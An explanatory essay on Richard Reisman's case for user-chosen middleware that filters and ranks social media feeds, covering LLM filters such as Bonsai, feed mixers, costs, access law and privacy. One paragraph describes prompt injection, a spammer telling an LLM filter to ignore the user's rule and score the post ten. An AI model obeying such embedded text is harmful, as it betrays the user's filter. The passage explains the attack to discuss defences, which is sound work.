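# Richard Reisman on AI, content moderation and user-chosen control of social media feeds

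## Reisman's starting point: the freedom to choose what one sees

Richard Reisman is a media-technology inventor and policy writer who argues that people should choose for themselves who filters and ranks what they see online. He has spent decades building online services and designing systems for collaborative work, and he holds over 50 patents. More than 200 companies licensed them, according to *Richard Reisman* (2025), a profile on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank where he is a non-resident senior fellow. He also writes often for Tech Policy Press, an online publication. He builds on an older argument about listening to claim that artificial intelligence may make personal filtering cheap enough to be practical, and that it may also give social media companies better tools for steering their users.

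When someone opens a social media app in the morning, the accounts she follows may have posted several hundred items overnight, and strangers millions more. The app shows her a few dozen of these in an ordered stream, which is her feed. The software that selects and orders the items is a recommender. When it puts her sister's holiday photographs above a stranger's joke, it is doing curation, which means making some items more prominent than others. When the company deletes a fake investment offer or covers a gory picture with a warning, it is doing moderation, which deals with content that someone has judged harmful or against the rules. The line between the two is blurry. If the joke is ranked so low that she never reaches it, the reason may be that it was offensive or merely that it was dull, and she misses it either way. Daphne Keller, who runs Stanford's programme on platform regulation,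 called the two "increasingly fluid" in a panel discussion, published as a transcript in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (Hendrix, 2021).

Middleware is independent software that sits between a platform and its users and does one or both of these jobs on the users' behalf. Users choose it themselves, which distinguishes it from a platform's own settings and from the tools a platform buys. Many platforms let people switch between a chronological feed and a ranked one, or block posts containing certain words, but the company designs those options, and a user who dislikes both feeds has no other choice. Platforms also buy filtering tools from outside firms, but then the platform decides what the tool should catch. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, add that middleware should be composable, so that a user can combine one provider's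 ranking with another's filter. Block Party, a simple example, let Twitter users block or mute accounts and keywords in bulk. Its makers turned to a privacy product after Twitter began charging for the access the tool needed.

Luke Hogg of the Foundation for American Innovation and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University edited that 2024 report after a symposium that the foundation held with the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. Reisman was one of seven contributors, along with Keller and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, credits him as "a principal author" in its biography, *Richard Reisman*. The contributors adopt his phrase "freedom of impression" and cite his essays on reputation. They also set out many doubts about middleware, which are as much his as the enthusiasm is.

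Reisman (2024), in *Three Pillars of Human Discourse*, credits the impetus for the movement towards user-controlled feeds to the technology writer Mike Masnick, a Stanford working group under Fukuyama, and newer decentralised networks. Masnick made his case in a 2019 essay, now online as the Knight Institute's *Protocols Not Platforms*. His model was email, which runs on shared standards, so a person who tires of Gmail can move to another provider and still write to people who use it. Masnick wanted social media to work the same way, with many competing interfaces and filters on a common network. He observed that abuse is partly subjective, since one person may see harassment where another sees a strongly put opinion, and neither need be wrong. A single set of rules for hundreds of millions of posts a day cannot settle such cases, so he would let people set their own tolerances.

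The Stanford group reached a similar conclusion by a different route. The university convened it in January 2020 to study the scale and power of the big platforms, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. Fukuyama told the 2021 panel that the group had begun with antitrust law but decided it was the wrong approach, because it deals with economic harm and the members were worried about political power. Breaking up Facebook might take ten years, he said, and one of the pieces would probably grow to replace it. He compared a platform's control over political speech to a loaded gun. People may trust whoever is holding it now, but the lasting remedy is to take the gun away. The group therefore proposed handing the moderation of political content to a layer of competing firms.

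### Thought as a cycle

Reisman begins with how people think, whereas Masnick began with disputes over speech and Fukuyama with power. His fullest account is *New Logics for Governing Human Discourse in the Online Era* (2024), a policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It describes a cycle in which a person expresses a thought and others ignore, repeat, correct or dispute it. Reisman calls this stage social mediation, and he includes in it the taverns, churches, unions, newspapers and universities through which messages have long passed. The messages that survive reach people as impressions, which prompt their next thoughts. Because most of what people know comes from others and not from direct experience, whoever controls which messages reach them influences what they think.

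Freedom of impression is the freedom to choose whom to listen to and whom to ignore. Reisman thinks the term sounds odd only because people took this freedom for granted. In *From Freedom of Speech and Reach to Freedom of Expression and Impression*, Reisman (2023) points to the coffee houses and salons of the eighteenth century, where a citizen who disliked the talk could leave and find other company. Broadcasting later restricted who could speak, because channels were few and expensive, but the audience could still change channels.

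This account idealizes the past a little, since plenty of people lived with one church, one employer and one newspaper without having chosen any of them. But the argument requires only that no single company used to arrange what each person heard, item by item, which is true.

The volume of posts has grown beyond what anyone can read. X, formerly Twitter, carries perhaps 500 million a day, by the estimate that Hogg and colleagues use, so something has to choose which ones a user sees. The platforms took on that task and ranked posts largely by how other users had reacted to them, because people who keep reacting keep seeing advertisements. Reisman accepts that a feed must be selective, but he objects to the platforms doing the selecting.

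He distinguishes three points in the cycle where someone can intervene. Removal acts on expression, when a post enters the network and before anyone sees it. Friction acts on mediation, for instance by slowing a post that is spreading suspiciously fast. Selection acts on impression, by determining what each user sees. Platforms now intervene at all three. Reisman would make removal a last resort, and he thinks only users and the agents they choose can legitimately have the dominant say over selection.

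Reisman also makes an economic argument, which is harder to dismiss than the historical one. Carrying messages between billions of people becomes cheaper and more useful as the network grows, so a very large system can do it well. Judging messages gains much less from size. A phrase that is harmless in one community can be a slur in another, and a company that serves both has to learn each community's usage separately. Reisman concludes that the two tasks need different kinds of management. In the 2021 panel, Nathalie Maréchal, then at the research group Ranking Digital Rights, drew nearly the opposite conclusion about moderation. She said it takes so many languages and so much specialist knowledge that a few large bodies under close oversight might do it better than many small ones. She thought competing recommenders were more feasible. If she is right, the case for user choice is much stronger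 for ranking than for moderation.

### Delegation and the forgotten clause

Freedom of impression would be worth little if users had to sort through every post themselves. In *Protecting Freedom of Thought by Deciding What Information You Consume*, Reisman (2024) acknowledges that most lack the skill and patience for that. He proposes that a user delegate the composing of her feed to one or more services, which she could dismiss at will. She might give some weight to the judgement of a newspaper, some to her church and some to a professional society, and change the proportions when she sits down to work. Bluesky, a social network whose users can subscribe to feeds that other people have built, already offers a version of this, and in the CIGI brief Reisman extends the idea to personal AI agents.

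In *Delegation, Or, The Twenty Nine Words That The Internet Forgot* (2022), he and Chris Riley, a specialist in internet governance, trace delegation back to Section 230, the 1996 US law best known for shielding websites from liability for what their users post. The law opens with a statement of policy in which Congress committed to encouraging technologies that "maximize user control over what information is received by individuals". Reisman and Riley treat this as an early recognition of the listener's side of free speech. They connect it to a business idea from 1997, the "infomediary", a firm that would hold a person's data and deal with online services on that person's behalf.

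The clause is a statement of purpose, which Reisman and Riley themselves call aspirational, and it gives no one a legal right to bring an agent onto Facebook. For a possible source of that right, they point to the ACCESS Act, a 2019 Senate bill that would have required platforms to let users authorise a third party to manage their content and settings. Fukuyama and Keller both told the 2021 panel that they did not expect platforms to open up without a legal requirement of this kind.

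User control also has an advantage under American constitutional law. On that panel, Reisman asked Keller whether the First Amendment already contained a freedom of impression. She answered a related question about reach, saying that a statute limiting the amplification of lawful speech faces the same scrutiny as one banning the speech altogether. Governments therefore cannot get around the protection of speakers by limiting their reach instead of banning their speech. But a private person who declines to listen violates nobody's rights, and Reisman says people have always been free to plug their ears.

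Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, doubts that users can take on this much responsibility. At a Knight Institute event in March 2026, he argued that platforms know far more than their users and exploit the gap, and that treating the user as the solution "doubles down on the problem we have now" (Tyler, 2026, *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control*). Delegation partly answers this objection, since a competent agent knows more than the user, though still less than the platform.

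### Why choice needs company

Reisman himself complains in *Three Pillars* that the debate over middleware, including the case its supporters make, focuses too narrowly on individual agency, and he considers two other things alongside it.

Reisman defines agency as the freedom and ability to choose what messages one hears, thinks about and says, and which groups one associates with. Social mediation is the work other people do together on a message before it arrives, as they filter it, reconsider it and put it in their own words. The person receiving the message must have chosen the networks that do this work. Reputation is knowledge of how far one can trust a source's messages. It can attach to a book as well as a person, and a source may deserve trust on one subject but not on another.

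The pandemic offers a good example, which comes from Hogg and colleagues and not from Reisman alone. Emergency room doctors, many with small accounts, often had authoritative things to say and posted far more often than official institutions, but readers struggled to find them. Anyone could also open an account and claim to be such a doctor. Full control over their feeds would not have helped readers tell which doctors were real. They needed other clinicians to share the sound posts and dispute the rest, and some record of whose advice had proved reliable.

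Each pillar can fail in its own way, and Reisman relies on the other two to limit the damage. Choice alone may lead to poor choices and a fragmented public, the fear critics raise most often. Mediation can become paternalism or the tyranny of a majority unless people can leave. Reputation attracts cheats, who have a harder time when a community checks claims before repeating them and users can drop unreliable raters. This is plausible as a design, but Reisman cites no trial that built all three together and measured the result. He is also clear that middleware supplies only a foundation, on which people and communities would have to build.

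### A post its target never sees

Suppose, as a hard case for the principle, that a parent posts a cruel message about a schoolteacher. It mocks her looks and voice and invites others to join in, but it is lawful, makes no threat and states no falsehood. The teacher's filter hides the post from her, but her colleagues, pupils and the other parents all see it.

Freedom of impression lets her avoid reading the message and the two hundred replies beneath it. The parent has lost no right to speak, and no company has had to decide for everyone whether this was harassment or just harsh comment. But much of the injury lies in what other people now think and do, which her filter does not change. The 2024 report, to which Reisman contributed, concedes that hiding such content from its target "does little to mitigate the harm if the content remains visible to others". She may even be worse off than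 before, since she walks into her classroom without knowing what everyone there has read. She also cannot appeal to freedom of impression to stop others from reading the message, because they have the same freedom to choose what they see.

Reisman has replies that draw on other parts of his scheme. Other people's agents may also push the post down, and in the CIGI brief he reasons that speech which reaches few listeners does little harm. That is a fair rule of thumb for rumours among strangers, but it doesn't protect the teacher, because the thirty people in her classroom are the ones who matter. Friction would help more. In the 2021 panel he suggested some coordinated control of flow to stop a cascade before it overwhelms the filters, which could weaken a pile-on. But somebody would have to operate it for the whole network, and the listener would no longer be in control. His scheme also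 relies on reputation, since a parent who bullies loses standing and others stop passing the messages on. Small communities have long worked this way when the bully cares about the community's opinion and the community doesn't enjoy the bullying.

The remaining option is removal. Reisman told the same panel that blocking should be for "clearly criminal things", such as incitement to violence, and should be rare even then. Under that rule, the post about the teacher stays up. That outcome is defensible, because a rule broad enough to remove the post would also remove much of the criticism that people in public jobs ought to face. But this is the familiar defence of free expression, which leaves the person under attack exposed to harm, and her right to choose what she sees does little to reduce that harm.

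## How AI could make personal filtering and ranking practical

The teacher's filter would have to hide posts that mock her looks but let through complaints about homework. Until recently, only specialists could build such a filter. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can follow written instructions, may let her create one by describing it in a sentence.

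Reisman has written only briefly about how AI could make personal filtering and ranking practical, and more about convenience than money. He is plainest in *Original Branding* (2025), a blog post that borrows Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind. He predicts that AI will "increase the ease of use, and the usable power of the bicycles", but insists that "the primary intelligence and judgment must come from the humans" who use them. In notes for a 2024 talk, *Middleware Agents for Distributed Control of Internet Services*, he lists better algorithms and support for mediation among the uses of AI inside social media. In *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human* (November 2026), he observes that AI has begun to take over some of social media's filtering. He doesn't estimate the savings in any of these pieces.

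He and Renée DiResta also argued for middleware in *How to Reclaim Social Media from Big Tech*, a July 2025 article for the online magazine Persuasion. Reisman announced it on Bluesky, calling middleware "an idea whose time has come". The article opens with the partisan turn of technology executives, which is a political rather than technical reason to act now. The claim that LLMs make filtering cheaper therefore rests mainly on others' work, chiefly that of computer scientists who have built such filters.

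### From keyword lists to written instructions

The simplest filter is a list of keywords. If the teacher blocks the word "ugly", she misses a friend's post about an ugly jumper but still sees the post that compares her face to a dropped pie. A trained classifier does better. People label thousands of posts as mockery or not, and software adjusts a statistical model until it reproduces their labels. But each new rule needs new labels, and while a platform can afford them for a rule covering hundreds of millions of users, a parish or a single teacher cannot.

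An LLM can apply a rule that it wasn't trained on. The software sends it the rule, written as a sentence, along with each post and a request for a score. Ordinary code then sorts the posts by score, and the user can change the rule by editing the sentence.

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system of this kind for Bluesky. A user types what she wants to see, such as thoughtful posts from climate policy experts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, suggests accounts, lists and searches to draw on, and drafts rules that she can edit. Ordinary code then collects up to 100 posts from each source and checks for new ones every half hour. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 10 against her rules. A post she would strongly prefer gets at least 8, and one that her rules do not mention gets 3 or 4. The system drops posts that score 0 and ranks the rest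 by relevance, recency and popularity, using weights that she sets.

Bluesky users could already build feeds with the independent tools Graze and Skyfeed, but these require them to describe what they want using keywords, filters and pattern-matching expressions. It isn't obvious how to express a preference for "thoughtful" posts that way. In an earlier experiment that El Malki and colleagues cite, Wang and colleagues compared labelling examples, writing rules and instructing a language model as ways for ordinary users to build a filter. Instructing a model let people quickly build a personal filter that performed well.

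Such filters still make plenty of mistakes. To check Bonsai, seven annotators each judged 60 posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds against the rules the feeds' owners had written. They rated 70% of the posts relevant or better and 16% not relevant, and they thought the system should have excluded another 7%. At that rate, a user reading fifty posts would see three or four that she had asked not to see. That is tolerable in a feed about climate policy but much less so in one meant to keep out abuse. The annotators judged only posts in the finished feeds, so their figures don't measure how many good posts the filter hid. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so the error rates are probably lower now.

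Some posts will stay difficult even for a strong model because their meaning depends on context outside the post. "Lovely outfit today" may be a compliment or the fortieth message in a harassment campaign against a teacher, and the model would need the earlier messages to tell which. Sarcasm between friends and dialect pose the same problem. With dialect, an LLM has an advantage over a classifier with fixed labels because a community can explain its usage in the instructions, though someone has to notice the model's mistake and write the explanation.

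People who write posts can also attack the filter. The model receives the post and the user's rule together as text, so a spammer can add a line telling the model to ignore the rule and give the post a ten. Developers can mark the post as untrusted and train models to ignore such commands, which reduces the risk without removing it. Having many different filters also offers some protection, because a trick that works on one won't necessarily work on the others, but this protection is weaker if most of the filters run on the same few models.

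### Many rankers and one mixer

A single rule rarely makes a good feed. In another blog post, *Beyond the State of the Art in Social Media (and AI)* (2025), Reisman sets out a design for combining many rules. He treats both moderation and curation as ranking, which moves valuable posts up and unpleasant ones down. The worst posts rank so low that they never appear in the feed, though users could still open the legal ones on request.

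Many small services would do the basic ranking, each for a narrow purpose such as a subject, a style or a mood. Users would blend several of these rankings into one feed with a tool called a feed mixer, and could change the weight of each whenever they liked. Reisman compares the mixer to the console a sound engineer uses to balance voices and instruments. Users could save their favourite settings and switch between them, for example using one for the morning news and another for the evening.

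In an invented example, post A, about a national election, scores 0.9 from a news ranker and 0.2 from a ranker for local interest. Post B, about a closed bridge, scores 0.3 and 0.8 from the same rankers. The mixer multiplies each score by the weight the user has given that ranker, then adds the results for each post.

| User's weights | Post A | Post B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News 0.7, local 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69 | 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45 | A |
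| News 0.3, local 0.7 | 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 | 0.09 + 0.56 = 0.65 | B |

The user has reversed her feed by moving one slider, and no model had to judge either post again.

This scheme works less well for moderation than for curation. Suppose she replaces the local ranker with one for safety and keeps its weight at 0.3. A post that scores 1.0 for news and zero for safety ends up with 0.70, just above Post A's score. The mixer therefore needs a threshold, so that a very low safety score removes a post regardless of its other scores. Bonsai's rule about zeros is one such threshold, and Reisman's "downranking with extreme prejudice" amounts to the same thing.

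Scores from different services may not be comparable either. If a local ranker gives nearly every post 0.8 or more, its slider will hardly affect the order. Bonsai avoids this by using a weighted Borda count, in which a post earns points for its position in each ranking rather than for its raw score, and the user's settings determine how much each ranking's points count. This method ignores the gaps between scores, so a post that narrowly leads a ranking gets the same number of points as one that leads by a wide margin.

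This mixing doesn't require an LLM, and the rankers being mixed need not use one either. A ranker can be anything that puts posts in order, including the time of posting or a count of likes. Bonsai measures popularity by adding a post's likes, three times its reposts and twice its replies. An LLM is useful when a ranker must judge a post's meaning. It could also adjust the sliders for a user who would rather type "less politics until Monday" than move them herself.

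### Familiar names and rated raters

Most people could not manage a console with forty sliders, and Reisman expects brands to spare them the work. Viewers choose between CNN, Fox and PBS without reading anyone's editorial policy, because they know roughly what each offers. In *Original Branding* he imagines the New York Times offering rankers that people could choose in the same way. One might rank posts from across a social network by how Times subscribers had responded to them, and another by the judgement of Times editors. A reader could use the first without the second. He thinks that the Times could soon begin a trial on Bluesky, but that a library or a bowling league would need a shared supplier to run the software.

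The comparison with television is only partly reassuring, because a broadcaster chooses every programme on its channel. A newspaper that ranks strangers' posts puts its name to posts its staff haven't read, and some will embarrass it. Still, a brand's ranking only needs to be good enough to save people from configuring a feed themselves, and a dissatisfied user could turn its slider down.

Reisman proposes to "rate the raters and weight the ratings" to decide whose reactions should count. He presents this as an extension of PageRank, the Google algorithm that gives more weight to links from important pages. A rater likewise gains reputation when reputable people value her judgement, and her ratings then count for more. Since each reputation depends on the others, the software would start with rough values and recalculate until they settled. Reisman would keep separate scores for each subject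 and community.

Suppose two experienced nurses, each with a reputation of 0.9 on medical matters, rate a post about vaccines at 0.8. Twenty new accounts with reputations of 0.01 then rate it at zero. A plain average gives the post 0.07, which would rank it low. Weighting each rating by the rater's reputation gives it 0.72. The score would be the same whether the twenty accounts belonged to one person with a grudge or to twenty newcomers who happened to be right.

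This too requires only records of who rated what, not an LLM, and there is some evidence that ranking by trusted people's judgement works. Cura, an earlier research system that El Malki and colleagues describe, used a language-processing model to predict from a community's upvotes which posts a chosen curator would endorse. Its feeds matched the curators' preferences and halved antisocial behaviour without extra moderation work. This approach is much closer to Reisman's idea than a filter that relies only on an LLM's reading of each post. Bonsai lets users draw on lists and feeds that other people have assembled, but the model produces the relevance score. A cheap LLM filter gives people more choice, but most of the work of mediation and reputation remains to be done.

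### What a day's filtering would cost

Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. If a user's filter checks 500 posts a day at 150 tokens each, the posts come to 75,000 tokens of input. Sending them in batches of twenty, with 200 tokens of instructions per batch, adds another 5,000. At ten tokens per score, the model also produces 5,000 output tokens, which usually cost more than input tokens.

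The cheapest commercial models in 2025 cost about 10 cents per million input tokens and 40 cents per million output tokens. At those prices, the filter would cost one cent a day, or 30 cents a month. A model 25 times as expensive would raise the bill to $7.50 a month, which many people would refuse to pay. Ten separate rankers, each checking every post with the cheap model, would cost $3 a month.

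Reisman's branded services would cost less per user because subscribers can share the cost of scoring posts. A newspaper's ranker can score a post once and use the result for every subscriber, whereas the teacher pays the full cost of applying a private rule. Small models that run on a person's own phone, which Reisman mentioned in his 2024 talk, would remove the provider's charge, though they may be less accurate.

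All of this assumes that something has already cut the network's output down to 500 posts. Scoring all of the roughly 500 million posts that X carries each day would take 75 billion input tokens. At the cheap rate, that would cost a single ranker $7,500 a day before instructions and output, which is more than a small provider could pay. The 2024 middleware report similarly notes that a moderation filter handles only the small volume of posts already selected for one user, while a service that ranks a whole network must receive and index everything. LLMs make the last stage of selection much cheaper, but the earlier stages still depend on conventional tools such as indexes and lists of accounts.

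Bonsai does not test affordability. El Malki and colleagues used GPT-4o partly because their institution had credits for it, and they suggest that lighter models could do the scoring. They also list cost, delay and safety among the reasons LLM recommenders had not spread widely by 2025. Building a feed costs more than keeping it current, since twenty sources can supply up to 2,000 posts at once. Bonsai's users also regenerated their feeds by hand a median of six times each during the trial.

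### Filters that people have used

Bluesky is the best evidence that outsiders can run feeds for a large network. When a user opens a custom feed, the app gets the list of posts to show from the feed builder's server, so the builder doesn't need a separate app. In an essay for American Purpose, a magazine that Fukuyama founded, Reisman cites Blacksky, which combines human and machine judgement in feeds designed to protect Black users. He also cites Graze, which supplies tools to feed builders. These services show that the arrangement works on a network of some 40 million users whose operator wants it to, but they are little evidence that it would work where the operator doesn't.

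A browser extension can rerank a feed without the platform's cooperation, at least for an experiment. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, Science, 2025) describes a study of 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The extension intercepted the posts that X sent to each participant's browser, and an LLM identified those expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. For ten days the extension moved those posts down for some participants and up for others. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by more than two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer with less exposure and colder with more.

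The experiment shows that an LLM can rerank a live commercial feed quickly enough for ordinary use, and that the new order affects people. But the researchers chose the ranking rule, so the experiment did not test what users would have chosen. The extension also worked only on posts that X had already selected.

For *News Customization with AI* (2025), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues built a news app that uses AI to adjust how an article presents an event, such as how complex or opinionated it is, while the event itself stays the same. In large field experiments, users who could customize the articles got news closer to their stated preferences and were more satisfied with it. Most wanted more fact and less opinion, and this preference persisted, though a significant fraction asked for news that matched their politics. These results are encouraging for anyone who fears that users given control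 will mostly choose news that flatters their political views. But choosing the tone of a professional news article is easier than choosing among millions of posts by strangers.

Individuals can now also build their own filters. In *How I Fixed My LinkedIn Feed*, Brodzinski (2026) describes a prototype for which AI wrote the code, and reports that it gave him a feed built around connection rather than screen time. One technically minded blogger's experience proves little about the public, but a few years earlier even he would have had to write the code himself.

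The Bonsai trial covered a longer period of ordinary use. Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried it for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds between them. They found new material and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, and because an LLM handled the programming, beginners could start without technical knowledge. But users found it more work than they were used to, and some struggled with having to decide what they wanted. This supports Reisman's view that most people will want to hand those decisions to someone they trust.

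Engagement ranking demands no such effort, and people use it more. El Malki and colleagues cite figures from Twitter, where users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Based on their participants' comments, they favour a hybrid that combines what users ask for with what they click on. This would bring back some of the ranking Reisman objects to, but users could reduce its influence.

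## What cheaper filtering does not solve

Keller (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, supported middleware but named four problems that its advocates had to solve first. Outside firms would have to process a platform's enormous amount of data about as quickly as the platform does. Somebody would have to pay them. They would have to judge content in dozens of languages, which takes Facebook tens of thousands of moderators. And a filter might need to read posts that a user's friends had shared privately. The panel that Hendrix published later that year added two more problems. Nathalie Maréchal asked how anyone would get the platforms to cooperate, and Keller credited Reisman with raising the fear that people would shut themselves in echo chambers.

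LLMs help process and judge posts, at least once something has narrowed the stream to a few hundred. They help much less with permission, privacy, money and what people choose to read.

### Getting hold of the posts

Tracy Chou, a software engineer, built Block Party because Twitter let her block someone who had sent her a death threat but gave her no easy way to block the people who had liked it. Zuckerman and Brickman (2025), in *Improving Social Media with Middleware*, call this kind of tool "a feature request with teeth". But Block Party depended on Twitter's application programming interface (API), the channel through which outside software requests data, so Twitter could end the mass blocking by charging for access. An earlier tool, Block Together, let people share their lists of blocked accounts until Twitter stopped allowing exports. Facebook has also used its API against competitors.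 Singh (2025), in *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware*, recounts that after Twitter bought the video app Vine, Facebook changed its API so that Vine's users could no longer upload their videos to Facebook.

Reisman agreed at the panel that opening the platforms would probably take legislation. In *Three Pillars* he offers a more hopeful precedent, Apple's App Store. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007 with about a dozen apps, saw how much people wanted others, and opened the store a year later with about 500 from outside developers. But the platforms have less incentive to open up than Apple did. Outside apps made Apple's phones more valuable, whereas an outside filter may reduce the time people spend looking at a network's advertisements.

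The EU's Digital Markets Act obliges the largest online companies to let users, or third parties they authorise, export their data continuously and in real time. Hogg and colleagues thought this might help middleware, although platforms keep some discretion to refuse recipients they distrust. But access to a user's data doesn't include permission to reorder her feed. The Act also requires big messaging services to exchange messages with rivals, and in April 2026 the European Commission decided against extending that duty to social networks. According to its press release *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose*, a study had found "no clear demand" for the extension. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up* (Deeplinks, 2026) that the change would have let people move to a network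 with better privacy and keep in touch with friends on the old one. That would have made it easier to leave Facebook, but a filter needs access to the network its user stays on.

The American ACCESS Act comes closer to what Reisman wants. Senator Mark Warner and two colleagues reintroduced it in May 2025 as the Augmenting Compatibility and Competition by Enabling Service Switching Act. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, users could delegate access to agents registered with the Federal Trade Commission. These agents could charge fees but not exploit the data for their own profit. A press release from Warner's office, *As Big Tech Fights Antitrust Enforcement in the Courts* (2025), describes the agent's job as managing privacy and account settings, so a right to rank the feed might depend on how the commission wrote its rules. In May 2026, LegisTrack's page *ACCESS Act of 2025* still listed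 the bill only as introduced, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. A New York bill, S6686, would have suited Reisman better because it explicitly named feeds and recommendations and let agents both read and write data. Hogg and colleagues called it dormant in December 2024.

Singh doubts that a right of access would be enough, because a platform with its own recommender would keep finding technical ways to make rival ones work badly, and many users would stay with the familiar one anyway. Singh would therefore ban social media companies from offering recommenders. This would end the conflict of interest, but it would also reduce users' choice by taking away a feed that many of them like. The ban would probably also fail in American courts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most Supreme Court justices indicated that platforms have a constitutional right to apply their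 own editorial policies to their main feeds. Hogg and colleagues think a law that only required platforms to offer other rankings alongside their own would interfere less with that right, though platforms could still challenge it.

AI may help developers who work without a platform's permission. Software can skip the API and read a page as the browser displays it, and coding assistants make such software cheaper to write and to repair when the platform changes its pages. But they don't remove the legal risk. Facebook sued Power Ventures, which combined feeds from several networks, under anti-hacking law and put it out of business. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts, asked a federal court to protect a tool that would let Facebook users unfollow everyone at once. The judge dismissed the case in November 2024 because Zuckerman hadn't built the tool yet, but left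 him free to refile. Zuckerman and Brickman admit that even a win would not stop Meta, Facebook's owner, from making the tool hard to run.

### Posts meant only for friends

Keller imagines a user whose cousin shares breastfeeding photographs with a short list of friends and, in a private thread, calls covid vaccines a hoax. If the user's filter can't see either, the photographs stay private but the filter can't do anything about the vaccine claim. Fukuyama's group accepted that limitation, which is significant on Facebook. In data that Keller cites, the average user had 328 friends, and only about 54 of them had public statuses. If the filter can see everything, the user has given a company what her cousin shared with her in confidence. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a personality quiz on Facebook collected information on 87 million people in much this way.

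Reisman would give filters even more data. He told the panel that metadata, the record of who shared or reacted to what, matters more than the text of posts because it reveals whose judgement other people respect. This alarmed Keller, since such records often identify people who never signed up for the filter. Reisman suggested making the data anonymous, and wondered whether it was really private, given that people have always earned reputations by how they behave. Villagers do judge each other this way, but a database can keep every reaction for years, far more than a neighbour could remember. Anonymity is also hard to reconcile with his plan to rate the raters, which needs a lasting record of each rater.

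Reisman (2023) gives a fuller answer in *How Third-Party Social Media Middleware Can Protect Contextual Privacy*, which divides middleware into two layers. A few large "data infomediaries", accredited and tightly secured, would hold sensitive data and owe users a legal duty of loyalty. Many small filtering services, which he calls attention agents, would work through them. An infomediary could give an agent access to data for a limited time and purpose. Or the agent could "send the algorithm to the data", so that its software ran on the infomediary's machines and returned only the rankings.

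The article does not discuss LLMs, but an example shows how the design would work with one. Suppose a friend tells forty people that she is having tests for cancer, and one of them uses a filter that looks for medical misinformation. If the filter uses an ordinary commercial model, the platform sends the post to the filter's maker, which sends it to the model's provider. The friend has not agreed to share it with either company. Limiting how long they have access doesn't help much, because both have already received the post even if the contract requires them to delete it.

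Sending the algorithm works better, and LLMs make it simpler than it was in 2023. The infomediary can run a good open-weight model on its own servers, and each agent need send only its rule, a sentence or two of text. The post never goes to an outside provider. But the score can still reveal private information. A dishonest agent could submit the rule "give ten to any post whose author may be seriously ill" and learn about the tests from the score. To prevent this, the infomediary would have to send scores straight to the user's app, not to the agent, or audit the rules.

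A small model on the user's phone avoids most of this, since the friend has already shown her the post and nobody else receives it. But the phone has no data on how the wider network reacted, which is the metadata Reisman values most. His infomediaries would have that metadata, but they would also be an attractive target for hackers and governments. He expects several to compete under strict supervision, as firms do in finance. Singh, who builds on his defence, thinks technical designs cannot replace a privacy law, and would add licences or audits.

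### Who pays and who does the work

Cheap LLMs make filters less expensive to run, but someone still has to pay for them. Reisman suggests a "reverse meter". Households with solar panels earn credit for the power they send to the grid, and he thinks users should likewise earn credit for the attention and data they give to advertisers. Part of that credit would pay for their filtering services. If a network earned $6 a month from a user and passed on a tenth, the 60 cents would cover a basic LLM filter at 30 cents a month, but not ten separate rankers at $3. The platform also has no reason to hand over the money, so funding, like access, depends on getting platforms to cooperate. Fukuyama thought Congress might have to require the payment.

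Subscriptions avoid that difficulty. Block Party sold premium features to people who badly needed protection from harassment, but most people never change their default settings, let alone pay to replace them. Investors are also wary, because a platform can block a new product, copy it or sue its maker. Zuckerman's lab released a feed tool that showed users why they were seeing a post, and within a month Facebook had a similar feature. He doubts that Facebook copied it. An improvement that reaches everyone is good for users, but it leaves the outside developer with little to sell.

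Some filters make money at other people's expense. Grayjay, an app sold for a one-time fee, gathers videos from eight platforms and blocks YouTube's advertisements, so neither YouTube nor the video makers earn anything from those views. YouTube's lawyers have sent it two cease-and-desist letters. Zuckerman and Brickman want more middleware, but in this case they side with the video makers. They think Block Party, by contrast, benefited nearly everyone except harassers, including advertisers who don't want their brands beside abuse. A filter that leaves the advertisements in place can still cost a platform money if it leads users to scroll less.

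AI has changed the labour problem more than anything else on Keller's list. She pointed out that every filtering service might have to pay to translate the same viral, risqué Brazilian song, and might need its own expert on the slang of Kurdish militants. She proposed a shared database of such background facts, which nobody had built. A general LLM now supplies much of this information, though it may miss a gesture that acquired its meaning last week. She also warned that shared assessments could bring back the uniform judgement that middleware was supposed to replace. That could happen unintentionally if most filters rely on the same three or four models.

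Someone still has to care enough to run a filtering service. In the early 2000s the Internet Content Rating Association, a non-profit, planned to let users choose outside curators for their web browsers, perhaps using a block-list from a church or a list of approved sites from Planned Parenthood. Keller reports that the curators never turned up because the work was hard, thankless and unpaid.

On Bluesky, independent teams attach labels such as "hate speech" or "gore" to posts and accounts. Users who subscribe to a team decide whether to hide the labelled material, see a warning or ignore the label, and they can report posts to the team. According to Hogg and colleagues, teams struggled with the number of requests, and disagreements over moderation led some of them to disband. An LLM could sort the reports overnight and leave the volunteers only the doubtful ones, but those are the ones that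 cause quarrels. A person whose account is labelled "hate speech" will still want a human to explain or withdraw the label, and faster sorting won't settle disagreements between volunteers about what counts as hate.

### Whether a few filters would win

Even a market in which filter providers get paid might not keep many of them. Hogg and colleagues fear that most users won't look for a filter, and that the services that win will be those that recruit people at the lowest cost and hook them best. Singh gives a discouraging example from the European Commission's case against Microsoft, after which the Commission had computer users choose a web browser from a screen listing up to fourteen. Microsoft did lose its lead in browsers, but also in many countries that had no such screen.

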